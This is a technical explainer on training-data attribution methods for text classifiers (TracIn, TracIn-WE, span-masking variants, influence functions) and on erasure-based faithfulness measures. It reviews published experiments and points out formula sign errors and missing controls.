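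Almost all the measured sensitivities were close to zero. For nearly every test sentence, the two training sentences that mattered most were "outnumber the hits by three-to-one", labelled negative, and "a fresh infusion", labelled positive. Wei and colleagues infer that these two were the most important of the 50 for learning to classify sentiment in general. The first is also difficult, because "hits" is usually a positive word.

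Sensitivity can also be low for an example that strongly influenced the model during training. Once the classifier has fully learned a sentence, further training with or without it may make no measurable difference. A classifier can also be sensitive to a text it has never seen, and Wei and colleagues suggest applying further training to new data as well. A sensitivity ranking could therefore show an analyst which texts would make the classifier more confident that "we never feel anything for these characters" is negative, without showing which training examples led to that prediction.

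Even for that purpose, the two recurring sentences would provide little information specific to this review. But the 50 training sentences were a small random sample, and a search of the whole training set might find sentences to which this prediction is more sensitive.

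## Scoring single words through the embedding layer

A ranked list of training reviews doesn't show which of their words matter. In *First is Better than Last for Training Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) broke each review's score down by word. They computed TracIn only on the embedding layer, the first layer of a language network, where every word has its own parameters. They chose this layer mainly to avoid parameters that all the training texts share.

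### Pulls that cancel out

The problem with shared parameters is easiest to see with a bias, a number that the network adds to an output regardless of the input. Suppose a classifier is trained on 500 negative and 500 positive texts, each a single word that appears in no other training text. The classifier has one weight per word and one bias, and it initially gives every text a probability of 0.5. Each text's gradient then has two nonzero entries, one for its word and one for the bias. Both have size 0.5 and a sign that depends on the label.

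If a negative test text consists of the same word as one of the negative training texts, that training text gets a dot product of 0.5, with 0.25 through the word and 0.25 through the bias. The other 999 training texts share no words with the test text, but each still gets +0.25 or −0.25 through the bias, half the magnitude of the relevant text's score. Yet a training step on all the texts wouldn't change the bias, because 500 of them would raise it and the other 500 would lower it by the same amount.

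Yeh and colleagues call this the cancellation effect. They measure it by dividing the sum of the sizes of all the scores by the size of their sum:

$$C = \frac{\sum_{z}\sum_{z_{\text{test}}} \lvert I(z, z_{\text{test}}) \rvert}{\big\lvert \sum_{z}\sum_{z_{\text{test}}} I(z, z_{\text{test}}) \big\rvert}$$

Here *I* is the part of the TracIn score that comes from the parameters in question. For the example's test text, the ratio is 1 for the weight of its word and infinite for the bias.

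A high ratio doesn't prove that a parameter is useless for attribution, because at the end of ideal training the gradients of the training examples cancel out for every parameter, even those the model relies on most. We therefore have to test whether leaving out the parameters with high ratios improves the ranking, as Yeh and colleagues did with a retraining experiment.

For each test text, they removed the *k* strongest proponents, retrained the model several times, and averaged the change in its output for the correct label. They repeated this for several values of *k* and averaged the results. If removing 10, 20 and 30 proponents changed the output by −0.02, −0.04 and −0.09, the final score would be −0.05. They call this score AUC-DEL+ because it summarises the area under a curve of the change against *k*. AUC-DEL− is the same measure for opponents. A good ranking has a clearly negative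 AUC-DEL+ and a clearly positive AUC-DEL−.

The first test used a small convolutional network that sorts AG News articles into four categories with 87% accuracy. Excluding its word embeddings, the network has 21,222 parameters, of which only 102 are biases.

| Parameters used for the score | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing proponents | Change after removing opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
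| First layer (word embeddings) | 14.6 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second layer | 31.5 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third layer | 80.0 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last layer | 156.9 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers, without biases | 31.6 | −0.065 | 0.046 |
| All layers, with biases | | −0.036 | 0.011 |

The 102 biases alone had a ratio of 289.2. Leaving them out nearly doubled the effect of removing proponents and quadrupled the effect of removing opponents. (The paper's prose gives both pairs of figures the same label, but its table shows which is which.) Removing the last layer's opponents lowered the output for the correct label when it should have raised it.

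### A sum over shared words

The embedding layer is a large table with one row of numbers for each word. BERT-Base, the standard-sized version of BERT, has about 23 million parameters there, which would seem to make the layer a poor choice for saving computation. But a text's loss doesn't depend on the rows of words that it doesn't contain, so those rows have a gradient of zero. In the dot product of two texts' gradients, only the rows of words that occur in both texts contribute:

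$$\text{TracIn-WE}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \sum_{w \,\in\, z \,\cap\, z_{\text{test}}} \frac{\partial L(z)}{\partial \theta_w} \cdot \frac{\partial L(z_{\text{test}})}{\partial \theta_w}$$

Here θ<sub>w</sub> is the embedding of word *w* at checkpoint *i*, and WE stands for "word embedding". Each word's term is its contribution to the score. The three-word classifier worked the same way, but each word had a single weight instead of a row of weights.

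In the three-word classifier, all the words that two texts shared contributed equally. In a deep network their contributions differ, because the gradient of a word's embedding passes through all the higher layers and so depends on the rest of the text. Yeh and colleagues illustrated this with invented sentence pairs for MNLI, the inference task, that all contain "not". In one pair, "I do not like him" is inferred from a complaint that he is annoying. In another, "I do not like to read" is inferred from a complaint that reading is boring. The dot product of the two pairs' gradients for "not" was 0.34. The dot product with a pair in which "not" was part of "not only" was −0.05, although "not" was about equally important to the prediction in each case.

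A longer example comes from a classifier of toxic comments. The training comment, labelled non-toxic, calls someone "too lazy to fix tags yourself" and ends with "end it. kill it now." Yeh and colleagues scored it against two toxic comments. The first also calls someone too lazy, and the second mentions "the lazy days of summer" before politely urging the reader to commit suicide.

| Shared token | Contribution for the first toxic comment | Contribution for the second toxic comment |
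|---|---|---|
| "lazy" | −7.6 | −0.25 |
| "end" | −0.3 | −3.12 |
| "to" | −0.15 | 0.54 |
| "you" | −0.3 | 0.25 |
| "too" | −0.3 | |
| Marker at the start of the text | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Marker at the end of the text | −0.07 | −0.23 |
| Total score | −9.2 | −3.45 |

The training comment is an opponent of both toxic comments, as expected from its label. "Lazy" accounts for 83% of the first score and "end" for 90% of the second. The listed contributions add up to −9.0 and −2.98, so the totals presumably include a few shared tokens that the paper does not list.

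The signs in the table follow the convention used here, but the paper's own formula has a minus sign that would make the same comment a proponent. Vitel and Chhabra write the formula without it, as above.

A contribution of −7.6 for "lazy" is an estimate of how much the test loss would rise if a step on the training comment changed only the embedding of "lazy". This differs from the effect of deleting the word, because a real step also changes the parameters of the higher layers, and "lazy" can affect those updates too. The gradient for "lazy" also depends on the words around it, so deleting "end" from the training comment could change the contribution of "lazy".

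The tokens aren't always whole words. One non-toxic test comment used the word "assimilating", and its strongest opponents were toxic comments containing "pain in the ass" and "jack ass". Its strongest proponent was a harmless comment about the French politician François Asselineau. The paper lists "ass" as the most important token in all of them, apparently because BERT splits rare words into pieces. If the classifier treats the first three letters of "assimilating" as an insult, the word scores reveal a flaw that would be hard to spot from a list of comments alone.

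### Texts with no words in common

A sum over shared words can connect two texts that make the same point in different words, because BERT adds a marker to the start and end of every input. Any two texts therefore share at least these two tokens. The higher layers mix information from the whole text into each position, so the gradients of the markers' embeddings also reflect the rest of the text. In another set of invented sentences, the markers contributed 1.15 to the sum for two pairs about disliking something, and −0.05 when one of these was compared with a pair about playing the piano.

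The cancellation argument also applies to the markers, since every text uses them. When Yeh and colleagues scored texts with the markers alone, the rankings were about as poor as those from the last layer. On toxic comments, removing the proponents changed the output by 0.016, in the wrong direction.

To save memory, Yeh and colleagues also tried keeping only the ten positions with the largest gradients in each text. This also removes many unimportant words that would otherwise contribute a lot just because they are repeated, since a word's gradients add up over all its occurrences. They did not tune the number ten.

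Even without the shortcut, TracIn-WE is fast enough to be practical, though slower than using the last layer. On the small AG News network, comparing one test text with 50,000 training texts takes about 20 seconds once the gradients are available, compared with 0.4 seconds for the last layer. An influence function restricted to the second layer would take about 83 minutes.

### Removing the top-ranked texts

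The main retraining tests used three datasets. For toxic comments and AG News, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-Small, a much smaller version of BERT, on 50,000 training texts each, with accuracies of 96% and 90%. They used 40 test comments and 100 test articles, and removed between 10 and 100 training texts at a time. For MNLI, they used BERT-Base, the full training set and 30 test pairs, and removed between 20 and 5,000 examples. They retrained ten times for every combination of test text, method and number of removals.

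The toxicity experiment took 48,000 training runs of 10 to 20 minutes each on a graphics card. MNLI took 19,800 runs, each using 320 minutes of processor time on Google's TPU chips. All the runs used gradient descent with momentum, which is closer to TracIn's assumptions than AdamW is.

The first number in each table cell is the average change after removing proponents, and the second is the change after removing opponents.

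| Data and model | TracIn, last layer | Word-overlap baseline | TracIn-WE | TracIn-WE, ten positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT-Small | −0.013 / 0.023 | −0.067 / 0.063 | −0.100 / 0.149 | −0.099 / 0.151 |
| AG News, BERT-Small | −0.021 / 0.028 | −0.090 / 0.072 | −0.166 / 0.130 | −0.174 / 0.131 |
| MNLI, BERT-Base | 0.006 / 0.026 | −0.004 / 0.005 | | −0.198 / 0.169 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 0.001 / 0.003 | −0.001 / 0.006 | −0.030 / 0.033 | −0.038 / 0.030 |
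| Toxic comments with least word overlap, BERT-Small | −0.006 / 0.010 | | −0.018 / 0.026 | −0.016 / 0.026 |

With BERT, TracIn-WE had about five to eight times the effect of last-layer TracIn on the toxic comments and AG News datasets. Last-layer influence functions and representer points did no better than last-layer TracIn. The standard deviations for both datasets were below 0.01, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. On MNLI, removing 60 examples chosen with a variant of TracIn-WE changed the predictions more than removing 5,000 chosen with last-layer TracIn.

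These results are much better than those of the earlier deletion tests on BERT, where removing the 50 top-ranked examples often had little more effect than removing random ones. Unlike the earlier tests, these have no random control. But removing at most 100 of 50,000 texts hardly changes the label proportions, and the last-layer rankings serve as a partial control because their proponents also tend to have the test text's label.

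The effects for RoBERTa are about a third as large or less. The standard deviations are 0.013 to 0.022, so TracIn-WE's advantage over last-layer TracIn is only one to two standard deviations of the difference.

A good part of TracIn-WE's advantage comes from matching words. The baseline in the table keeps TracIn's two loss terms but replaces its similarity term with TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. It has roughly half the effect of TracIn-WE on toxic comments and AG News, and easily beats last-layer TracIn. On MNLI it has almost no effect, probably because a single "not" can reverse the label of an otherwise similar pair. TracIn-WE does work on MNLI, which is the best evidence that its scores capture context as well as vocabulary.

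For the last row of the table, Yeh and colleagues considered only the 5,000 training comments that shared the least vocabulary with each test comment. TracIn-WE kept a small advantage, which disappeared when they excluded the markers and other common tokens. Using the two markers alone gave −0.008 and 0.015, so stop words and punctuation apparently helped as well.

However, they had to freeze the word embeddings during training to get this result. With trainable embeddings, no method worked. Removing proponents slightly raised the output for the correct label, and removing opponents slightly lowered it. They attribute this to words with similar embeddings drifting apart when training adjusts only one of them. Freezing the embeddings keeps the words close, so what the model learns from one carries over to the other. But it also means that TracIn-WE can't estimate how much the embeddings' movement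 changed the loss, and works only as a measure of similarity between texts.

### Is cancellation the reason?

TracIn-WE's good results don't establish that cancellation is why last-layer TracIn does poorly. Another possible cause is that training texts with large loss gradients dominate the rankings. On toxic comments, an average of 49 of last-layer TracIn's 100 top-ranked texts were also among the 100 with the largest training-loss terms, but only 22 were among the 100 most similar texts. One training comment was among the top 20 proponents or opponents for 39 of 40 test comments. Yeh and colleagues didn't include the cosine version of last-layer TracIn, which might have removed much of this problem. Large loss gradients can't be the whole explanation, though, because the word-overlap baseline uses the same loss terms and does far better.

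Vitel and Chhabra tested the cancellation argument on eight language tasks, with four models of 355 million to seven billion parameters. They reversed 20% of the training labels, scored up to 4,500 training examples against 500 validation examples, removed the lowest-scoring 30%, and retrained. They measured cancellation on gradients instead of scores, dividing the summed lengths of the individual gradients by the length of the parameters' net movement. The embeddings had the least cancellation in all three models where they measured it. In Mistral 7B, the average ratio was 3.5 for the embeddings, about 16 to 18 for the attention layers and 20.5 for the classification head, the last layer. But in Llama-3.2 1B, it was 2.9 for the embeddings and only 3.1 for the classification head, and the attention layers between them had higher values, so cancellation doesn't always build up towards the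 last layer. Across layers, tasks and seeds, the ratio had almost no correlation with accuracy after retraining.

They also prove that a parameter with extreme cancellation can improve a ranking. Suppose a correctly labelled text and a mislabelled one push a parameter by equal amounts in opposite directions. The parameter doesn't move, so its cancellation ratio is infinite. But if a test text would also change this parameter, the parameter contributes positively to one training text's score and negatively to the other's, which can help to tell them apart.

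Their results for the last layer agree with those of Yeh and colleagues. With TracIn, it did worst or tied for worst on all four models. The embedding layer did best on the smallest model, RoBERTa-Large, while early or middle attention layers did better on the larger ones. The conflict over the first layer is smaller than the two papers' titles suggest, because TracIn-WE with ten positions tied for first among the TracIn variants on three of the four models and came second on the other. The results for one of these, Llama-3.2 1B, mean little, since no method beat removing random examples.

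Another experiment suggests that the last layer's scores contain more information than averaging reveals. Instead of averaging the scores, Vitel and Chhabra combined the validation examples' separate rankings by voting, so that a few very large scores could no longer decide the result. On Mistral, TracIn on the classification head rose from rank 12 to rank 1 among the combinations of method and layer. The amount of cancellation in that layer had not changed, which suggests that the dominance of large scores is a more serious problem than cancellation.

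Vitel and Chhabra looked for training examples that harm a model's overall accuracy, while Yeh and colleagues looked for those that affect one prediction, so neither paper settles the question for the other's purpose. Vitel and Chhabra also kept the embeddings frozen during training, so their scores for that layer again measure only similarity.

### Testing the words themselves

The deletion tests remove whole texts, so they can't validate the scores of single words. If removing the training comment about fixing tags changed a prediction, the cause could be the word "lazy", the sentence around it, or the label. A method could choose the right comments and still give high scores to the wrong words in them.

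In a test on words, Yeh and colleagues took 40 toxic or non-toxic comments that a BERT classifier had misclassified with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. For each comment, they found the 200 strongest opponents of the correct label and, in each one, replaced the word whose contribution was most negative with an empty filler token. They then retrained the classifier ten times.

| Change to the training data | TracIn-WE, ten positions | Influence function, last layer |
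|---|---|---|
| 50 strongest opponents removed | 73% of errors corrected | 33% |
| One word replaced in each of the 200 strongest opponents | 70% | 30% |

Retraining on unchanged data corrected 30% of the errors, because the classifier had already been undecided about these comments. The influence function therefore added almost nothing to this, while replacing 200 words chosen with TracIn-WE worked nearly as well as removing 50 whole comments. The classifier's overall accuracy fell by less than 0.02%.

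This is encouraging, but the two methods differed in the opponents they selected as well as the words they replaced. TracIn-WE's advantage may come entirely from finding better opponents, in which case replacing some other word in the same comments might have worked too. Replacing a random word in each of the same 200 opponents would have tested this. A stricter control would replace a shared word other than the one with the most negative score, since any word that the opponent shares with the test comment could have some influence.

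## Masking phrases and sentences to see what carries the influence

TracIn-WE's word scores cover only single tokens that two texts share. Masking can score a phrase or a whole sentence by replacing it with filler tokens and comparing the results before and after.

The analyst masks one span of the test text at a time and reruns the classifier. If masking "never feel anything" lowers the probability of "negative" for the example review from 0.95 to 0.60, while masking "these characters" lowers it only to 0.93, the first phrase is the one to explain. Next, the analyst masks spans in the training texts and recomputes those texts' attribution scores without retraining the classifier. The spans whose masking changes a score most carry the influence.

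A text of *n* words has *n*(*n* + 1)/2 unbroken spans, so the seven-word review has 28 and a 200-word review has 20,100. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), who developed the method in *On Sample Based Explanation Methods for NLP*, therefore suggest splitting texts into phrases or sentences first. Yu and colleagues could score the tokens of a training document directly because a language model has a loss for each one, but with a text classifier the analyst has to hide part of the text to find out what it contributes.

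### Scoring a span of a training text

If *z*<sup>−s</sup> is the training example *z* with span *s* masked and its label unchanged, the span's score is the TracIn score of *z* minus that of *z*<sup>−s</sup>. Both scores contain the same test gradient, so the difference simplifies to

$$\text{TracIn}^{+}(s, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_i \nabla L(\theta_i, z_{\text{test}}) \cdot \big[\nabla L(\theta_i, z) - \nabla L(\theta_i, z^{-s})\big]$$

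A positive value means that training on the text with the span lowers the test loss more than training on it without the span.

In the three-word classifier, the training text B, "great plot", had a score of −0.025 for the test text "slow plot". Masking "plot" leaves B with the gradient (−0.5, 0, 0), whose dot product with the test gradient (0, 0.5, 0.5) is zero. B's score becomes 0, so the score of "plot", which is the original score minus the new one, is −0.025. Masking "great" doesn't change B's score, so all of B's influence on this test text comes from "plot".

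This result is tidy only because training has not yet begun. Later, masking a span also changes how well the classifier fits the training text, which can outweigh the effect of the span. Suppose training has moved the weight of "slow" to −2 and left the other two at 0, and the training set contains an exact copy of the test text, also labelled negative. The classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.88 for both, and the copy's score is +0.0028. Masking "slow" leaves only "plot" in the copy and lowers its probability to 0.5. The gradient grows, and the score rises to +0.0060. TracIn<sup>+</sup> for "slow" is therefore about −0.003, which wrongly implies that the word worked against the prediction, even though it is the most informative word in an exact match.

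The problem comes from the training-loss term, 1 − *p*, which rises from 0.12 to 0.5 when "slow" is masked. Scaling the gradients to length one would help, because the score would then depend only on the cosine with the test gradient. That cosine falls from 1 to 0.71 when "slow" is masked, which gives the word a score of +0.29. Zhang and colleagues used unscaled gradients.

### Linking it to a span of the test text

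A second score, TracIn<sup>++</sup>, connects a span of the training text to a span *t* of the test text. The importance of *t* is the rise in test loss when the analyst masks it:

$$\text{importance}(t) = L(\theta, z_{\text{test}}^{-t}) - L(\theta, z_{\text{test}})$$

A training step on *z* moves the parameters by −η∇*L*(*z*), so to a first approximation it raises this importance by

$$\eta\,\big[\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}) - \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}^{-t})\big] \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

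Subtracting the same expression for the masked training text leaves the part that depends on *s*. Summed over several sets of parameters with equal weights, it becomes

$$\text{TracIn}^{++}(s, t) = \sum_i \big[\nabla L(\theta_i, z_{\text{test}}) - \nabla L(\theta_i, z_{\text{test}}^{-t})\big] \cdot \big[\nabla L(\theta_i, z) - \nabla L(\theta_i, z^{-s})\big]$$

At the three-word classifier's starting parameters, and with the learning rate of 0.1 included in the scores, the score linking "slow" in A to "slow" in the test text is +0.025, and the score linking "plot" in B to "plot" in the test text is −0.025.

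Changing the test text confirms both. Suppose one step applies the sum of the gradients of A and B, not their average. The weight of "slow" becomes −0.05, and those of "great" and "plot" become +0.05. The two words in the test text cancel out, so the probability of "negative" stays at 0.5. Deleting "slow" lowers it to 0.4875, and deleting "plot" raises it to 0.5125. The loss rises by about 0.025 in the first case and falls by about 0.025 in the second, as the scores predicted.

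The formula that Zhang and colleagues published has its first bracket reversed, which flips the sign of the score. Their derivation moves the parameters along the gradient, but gradient descent moves them against it. As printed, the formula gives "plot" in B a score of +0.025, although training on that word made "plot" in the test text count against "negative". If a training text is an exact copy of the test text and the same span is masked in both, the two brackets in the corrected formula are equal, so the score is a squared length and can't be negative. In the printed version, that score can't be positive, so ranking from high to low would put exact copies at the bottom.

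### Copies of the final model in place of checkpoints

Zhang and colleagues also doubted that ordinary TracIn is faithful to the final model, because it uses gradients from checkpoints that may be far from the final parameters. They instead take one training step from the final parameters on a random batch and save the result. They do this three times, from the same starting point each time, and compute the sums above over the three slightly different models. The version that scores whole texts is called TracInF.

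If the loss is smooth enough and the steps are short, the gradients barely differ between copies, and the result stays close to a dot product at the final parameters. It therefore measures the finished model's sensitivity to a text more than what the text contributed during training, and the low-loss penalty is strongest here.

### Results on restaurant and neighbourhood reviews

The experiments used aspect-based sentiment, where the classifier judges one aspect of a text at a time. MAMS, a set of restaurant reviews, has 11,186 training examples. A reviewer might call the service "impeccable" and add that "the food itself came up short". That review appears twice, labeled "positive" for "service" and "negative" for "food". Sentihood has 2,977 training examples about city locations.

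Such data suit a test of spans because each aspect has its own stretch of text. Zhang and colleagues located these stretches by asking a question-answering model questions such as "How is the service?", with simple rules as a fallback. In a sample of 100, about 70% of the model's spans matched exactly. The researchers removed texts with wrong spans from the test data but not from the training data. The classifiers were RoBERTa-Large models with only the last two layers and the output layer fine-tuned. Their accuracy was 88.3% on MAMS and 97.6% on Sentihood.

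They ranked training examples for 200 test texts from each dataset and judged the rankings in three ways:

- Semantic agreement is the average cosine between the representation of the test span and those of the top-ranked training spans, multiplied by 100. To represent a span, they subtract the model's representation of the masked text from that of the full text.
- Label agreement is the percentage of top-ranked training examples that have the test text's label.
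- Accuracy loss is the fall in test accuracy after retraining without the top 20% or 50% of the training set, ranked by scores summed over all the test texts.

In the table, IF stands for influence functions, and the plus signs mark the same two span-based extensions as they do for TracIn. Agreement is measured on the top ten training examples.

| Dataset and measure | IF | IF<sup>+</sup> | IF<sup>++</sup> | TracInF | TracIn<sup>+</sup> | TracIn<sup>++</sup> |
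|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAMS, semantic agreement | 14.22 | 17.17 | 21.74 | 15.89 | 22.65 | 23.92 |
| MAMS, label agreement | 21.63 | 25.66 | 65.41 | 38.20 | 8.60 | 78.03 |
| MAMS, accuracy loss, 20% removed | 9.80 | 5.64 | 3.55 | 9.80 | 11.89 | 16.05 |
| MAMS, accuracy loss, 50% removed | 28.55 | 1.47 | 18.14 | 22.30 | 5.64 | 18.14 |
| Sentihood, semantic agreement | 4.69 | 4.75 | 22.54 | 3.07 | 0.98 | 26.21 |
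| Sentihood, label agreement | 53.00 | 41.91 | 61.96 | 55.91 | 18.22 | 66.65 |
| Sentihood, accuracy loss, 20% removed | 10.56 | 16.21 | 6.91 | 9.23 | 6.91 | 9.23 |
| Sentihood, accuracy loss, 50% removed | 16.21 | 18.53 | 11.05 | 27.83 | 9.23 | 4.58 |

TracIn<sup>++</sup> has the highest semantic and label agreement on both datasets. It also needs far less computation than influence functions, which took about 20 minutes per test text. For a review that praised the food but complained about the service, TracIn<sup>++</sup> ranked another review that contrasted food and service first among the training examples, while the ordinary influence function ranked one about atmosphere and wine first.

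The semantic measure favours the span-based methods, though, because both subtract a masked text from a full text, using the same spans and the same model. A training span that changes the model's last layers in the same way as the test span will tend to score well on both. High agreement therefore shows that two similarly computed quantities rank texts similarly, but not that the training span caused anything.

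Label agreement is a more independent measure, and TracIn<sup>+</sup> scores far below chance on it. On MAMS, which has three labels, a random list would match the test label at least about a third of the time, but TracIn<sup>+</sup> matches it only 8.60% of the time. On Sentihood, which has two labels, it matches 18.22% of the time. Scores this low mean that the method systematically ranks examples with the right label below the others. The flaw in the copied-text example probably explains this. In a well-trained classifier, masking the relevant span makes the training text's gradient much larger, so the masked text dominates the difference. Because it enters with a minus sign, training examples with the test text's label get negative scores. Using gradients from the last layers may also hurt, since Yeh and colleagues suspect that those layers' representations discard too much detail to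 compare sentences well.

By the same reasoning, the printed TracIn<sup>++</sup> formula should also rank examples with the right label low, while the corrected one should rank them high. The reported 78.03% fits the corrected formula. Most likely the experiments used the right sign, or sorted that one list in the opposite direction, and the mistake is only in the printed formula. Anyone reimplementing the method from that formula should check the sign.

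The retraining results are inconclusive, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. On Sentihood, removing the top half by TracIn<sup>++</sup> score lowered accuracy less than removing the top fifth. The accuracy drops on MAMS all differ by multiples of about 2.08 points, which would happen if accuracy were measured on only 48 texts, each worth about two points. The table has no random removals for comparison. Zhang and colleagues conclude that retraining may be an unreliable measure, but with so little data, the results are equally compatible with the scores not predicting the effects of retraining.

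Their test of faithfulness has a different problem, which is that it compares the method with a one-model version of itself. They took TracIn<sup>++</sup> computed on the final model alone as the "ground truth" and measured how well other rankings correlated with it. TracIn<sup>++</sup> with three shifted copies reached a Spearman correlation of 0.60, IF<sup>++</sup> 0.59, and TracIn<sup>++</sup> with the three latest checkpoints 0.55. These results can show that the shifted copies stay closer to the final model than the checkpoints do, but not that the ranking identifies what determined the prediction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their ground truth may not be a valid explanation. The 0.60 is surprisingly low for copies that are one training step away from the final model. Perhaps most training examples score close to zero, where a tiny change is enough to reorder them.

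### From a word in the test text to words in the training texts

Meng, Fan and colleagues (2020) had already linked the two sides for single words in *Pair the Dots*, using influence functions. They start with a saliency score, the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to a test word's embedding, and pick the word with the highest score. They then treat that saliency as the thing to explain. If *w* is the saliency of the chosen word, giving the training example *z* slightly more weight changes it at the rate

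$$-\nabla_\theta w^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

This is the ordinary influence formula with the gradient of the saliency in place of the gradient of the test loss. To score a word within a training text, they replace it with a token for unknown words and take the difference in influence, much as TracIn<sup>+</sup> does.

One weak point is that the method sums the entries of an embedding's saliency to get a single number. This sum measures the effect of raising every number in the embedding by the same amount, a direction with no particular meaning. The usual practice of multiplying the gradient by the embedding at least relates the score to the word itself.

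In one example, a classifier wrongly labelled a Stanford Sentiment Treebank review as positive. The review begins "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film", and the salient word was "best". The influential training texts for that word included "another best of the year selection", so the classifier had apparently learned to treat "best" as praise even in the phrase "the best way to". For the test text "i loved it!", an older type of network was influenced by a training text about "an ideal love story", where "love" names a genre. BERT's list of influential texts contained no such confusion. Nearly all these training texts share the salient word or a close relative with the test text, so a keyword search would also have found many of them.

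Meng and colleagues also retrained BERT after editing the training texts but not their labels. For each test text, they picked influential training texts and replaced a word in each with a synonym, choosing the swap that should most reduce the saliency of the right word.

| Edited training texts per test text | Accuracy on IMDB film reviews | Accuracy on AG News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2% | 94.4% |
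| 1 | 68.1% | 76.8% |
| 2 | 52.0% | 63.3% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 36.2% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 6.9% |

The edits accumulate over the whole test set before the model trains again. IMDB has 25,000 test reviews and 25,000 training reviews, so one edit per test review makes as many edits as there are training reviews, and 20 per test review makes 500,000. The experiment therefore can't link any single prediction to the training words chosen for it. It also has no control with random synonyms.

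Random synonyms would probably not produce these numbers, though. Damaged training data should leave a two-label classifier near 50%, and getting every review wrong requires learning the labels backwards. Taken at face value, the result is strong evidence that the selection matters. But it is hard to believe, because the edited reviews mean much the same as before and keep their correct labels, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

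Meng and colleagues also tried a gentler version of the experiment to correct the model's errors. For each misclassified text in the development set, they added edited training texts that should make the model more likely to predict the right word. Adding four texts per error raised test accuracy by about one point, but adding more than eight lowered it. They didn't compare this with adding randomly edited texts.

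### Do the selected test words change the output?

Both methods name words or spans in the test text, and an analyst can check by erasure whether the model relies on them. Two measures are standard. As *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) explains, comprehensiveness is the change in the label's probability after removing the top *k* words, and sufficiency is the change when only those words remain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses log-probabilities and averages over a set *K* of sizes:

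$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x \text{ without its top } k)\big]$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K} \big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid \text{only the top } k \text{ of } x)\big]$$

Suppose removing "never" from the example review lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.70, and removing "anything" as well lowers it to 0.50. The comprehensiveness is 0.47. If keeping only "never" gives 0.80 and keeping only the two words gives 0.90, the sufficiency is 0.11. A good selection has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

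Neither number means much unless it is compared with the results of masking equally many words in the same test texts, chosen either at random or by an ordinary saliency method. No published study appears to have made this comparison for words, phrases or sentences selected with TracIn. Zhang and colleagues took the test spans from the aspect annotations and did not measure what masking them did to the output.

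The comparison would also be circular if the analyst had found the test span by masking, because a span chosen for moving the output most will necessarily move it more than random spans do. A fair test would use training-data attribution scores to choose the test words, then mask them and run the classifier. For example, it could choose the words whose removal most reduces the test text's scores with its strongest proponents, or those with the largest TracIn-WE terms.

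Words chosen by an attribution method may not affect the label more than randomly chosen ones. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) evaluates input-attribution methods by having an editor model rewrite the words they select and checking whether the label flips. Methods based on the size of the gradient did best with fine-tuned classifiers on SST-2 and IMDB, but no method consistently beat random selection on AG News.

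### How masked text can mislead

Erasure creates odd inputs that can push predictions towards a particular label. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies this effect, called missingness bias. It describes an image classifier that correctly found a brain tumour in a scan, but classified the scan as "healthy" once irrelevant parts of the image were blacked out, even though the tumour was still visible.

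They measure the bias from masking by comparing how often the model predicts each label on masked and unmasked inputs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the frequencies match. If a sentiment classifier calls half of all ordinary reviews negative but 80% of masked ones, the divergence is 0.19. Masking "never" in a negative review might then hardly lower the probability of "negative", because the mask itself raises it. In a positive review, every word would look important, because masking any of them would lower the probability of "positive".

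Sridhar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of medical exam questions, masking words by replacing them with a dummy string. Even after they fine-tuned the model on masked questions, the divergence was 0.17 on one set and 0.15 on the other, compared with about 0.006 for tables of patient data. Their own remedy fits a small linear correction to the model's outputs, without changing the model, so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the originals. The correction reduced the bias, but they showed better explanations only for brain scans.

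Masking random words for comparison removes much of the general tilt, because the tilt affects both selections. The comparison doesn't help if one selection leaves odder gaps than the other. In the example review, deleting "never" leaves an odder gap than deleting "for these characters".

The choice of filler can also determine which attribution method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Back to the Baseline* for linear models, where the output is a sum of weights times inputs. Setting an input to zero changes the output by the weight times the input, which favours methods that compute that product. Adding random noise changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, which favours methods that use the plain gradient. In their tests on photographs, the ranking of more than 15 attribution methods under deletion depended heavily on the filler. *Probabilistic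 Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) therefore advises comparing methods only under identical perturbations. A comparison of TracIn-selected words with saliency-selected ones should also repeat the test with several fillers.

Scores from different classifiers aren't comparable even with the same filler. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two linear models of four inputs, all set to 1. One has the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Ranking the inputs by their true contributions gives a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies on fewer inputs. On real text classifiers, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same dataset. An analyst who deletes training reviews, retrains and finds lower comprehensiveness therefore can't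 conclude that the explanations got worse, because the new classifier may rely on more words.

Some researchers avoid all-or-nothing deletion with "soft" versions of the measures, which hide each word with a probability that depends on its score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that this rewards methods with high scores overall. In a test of sufficiency on the seven-word review, a method whose scores average 0.7 keeps about five words, while one whose scores average 0.3 keeps about two. Huang and Chan therefore rescale every method's scores to keep the same expected number of words. TracIn's word scores would need this correction more than most, because they have no natural upper limit and have to be mapped into the range from 0 to 1 first.

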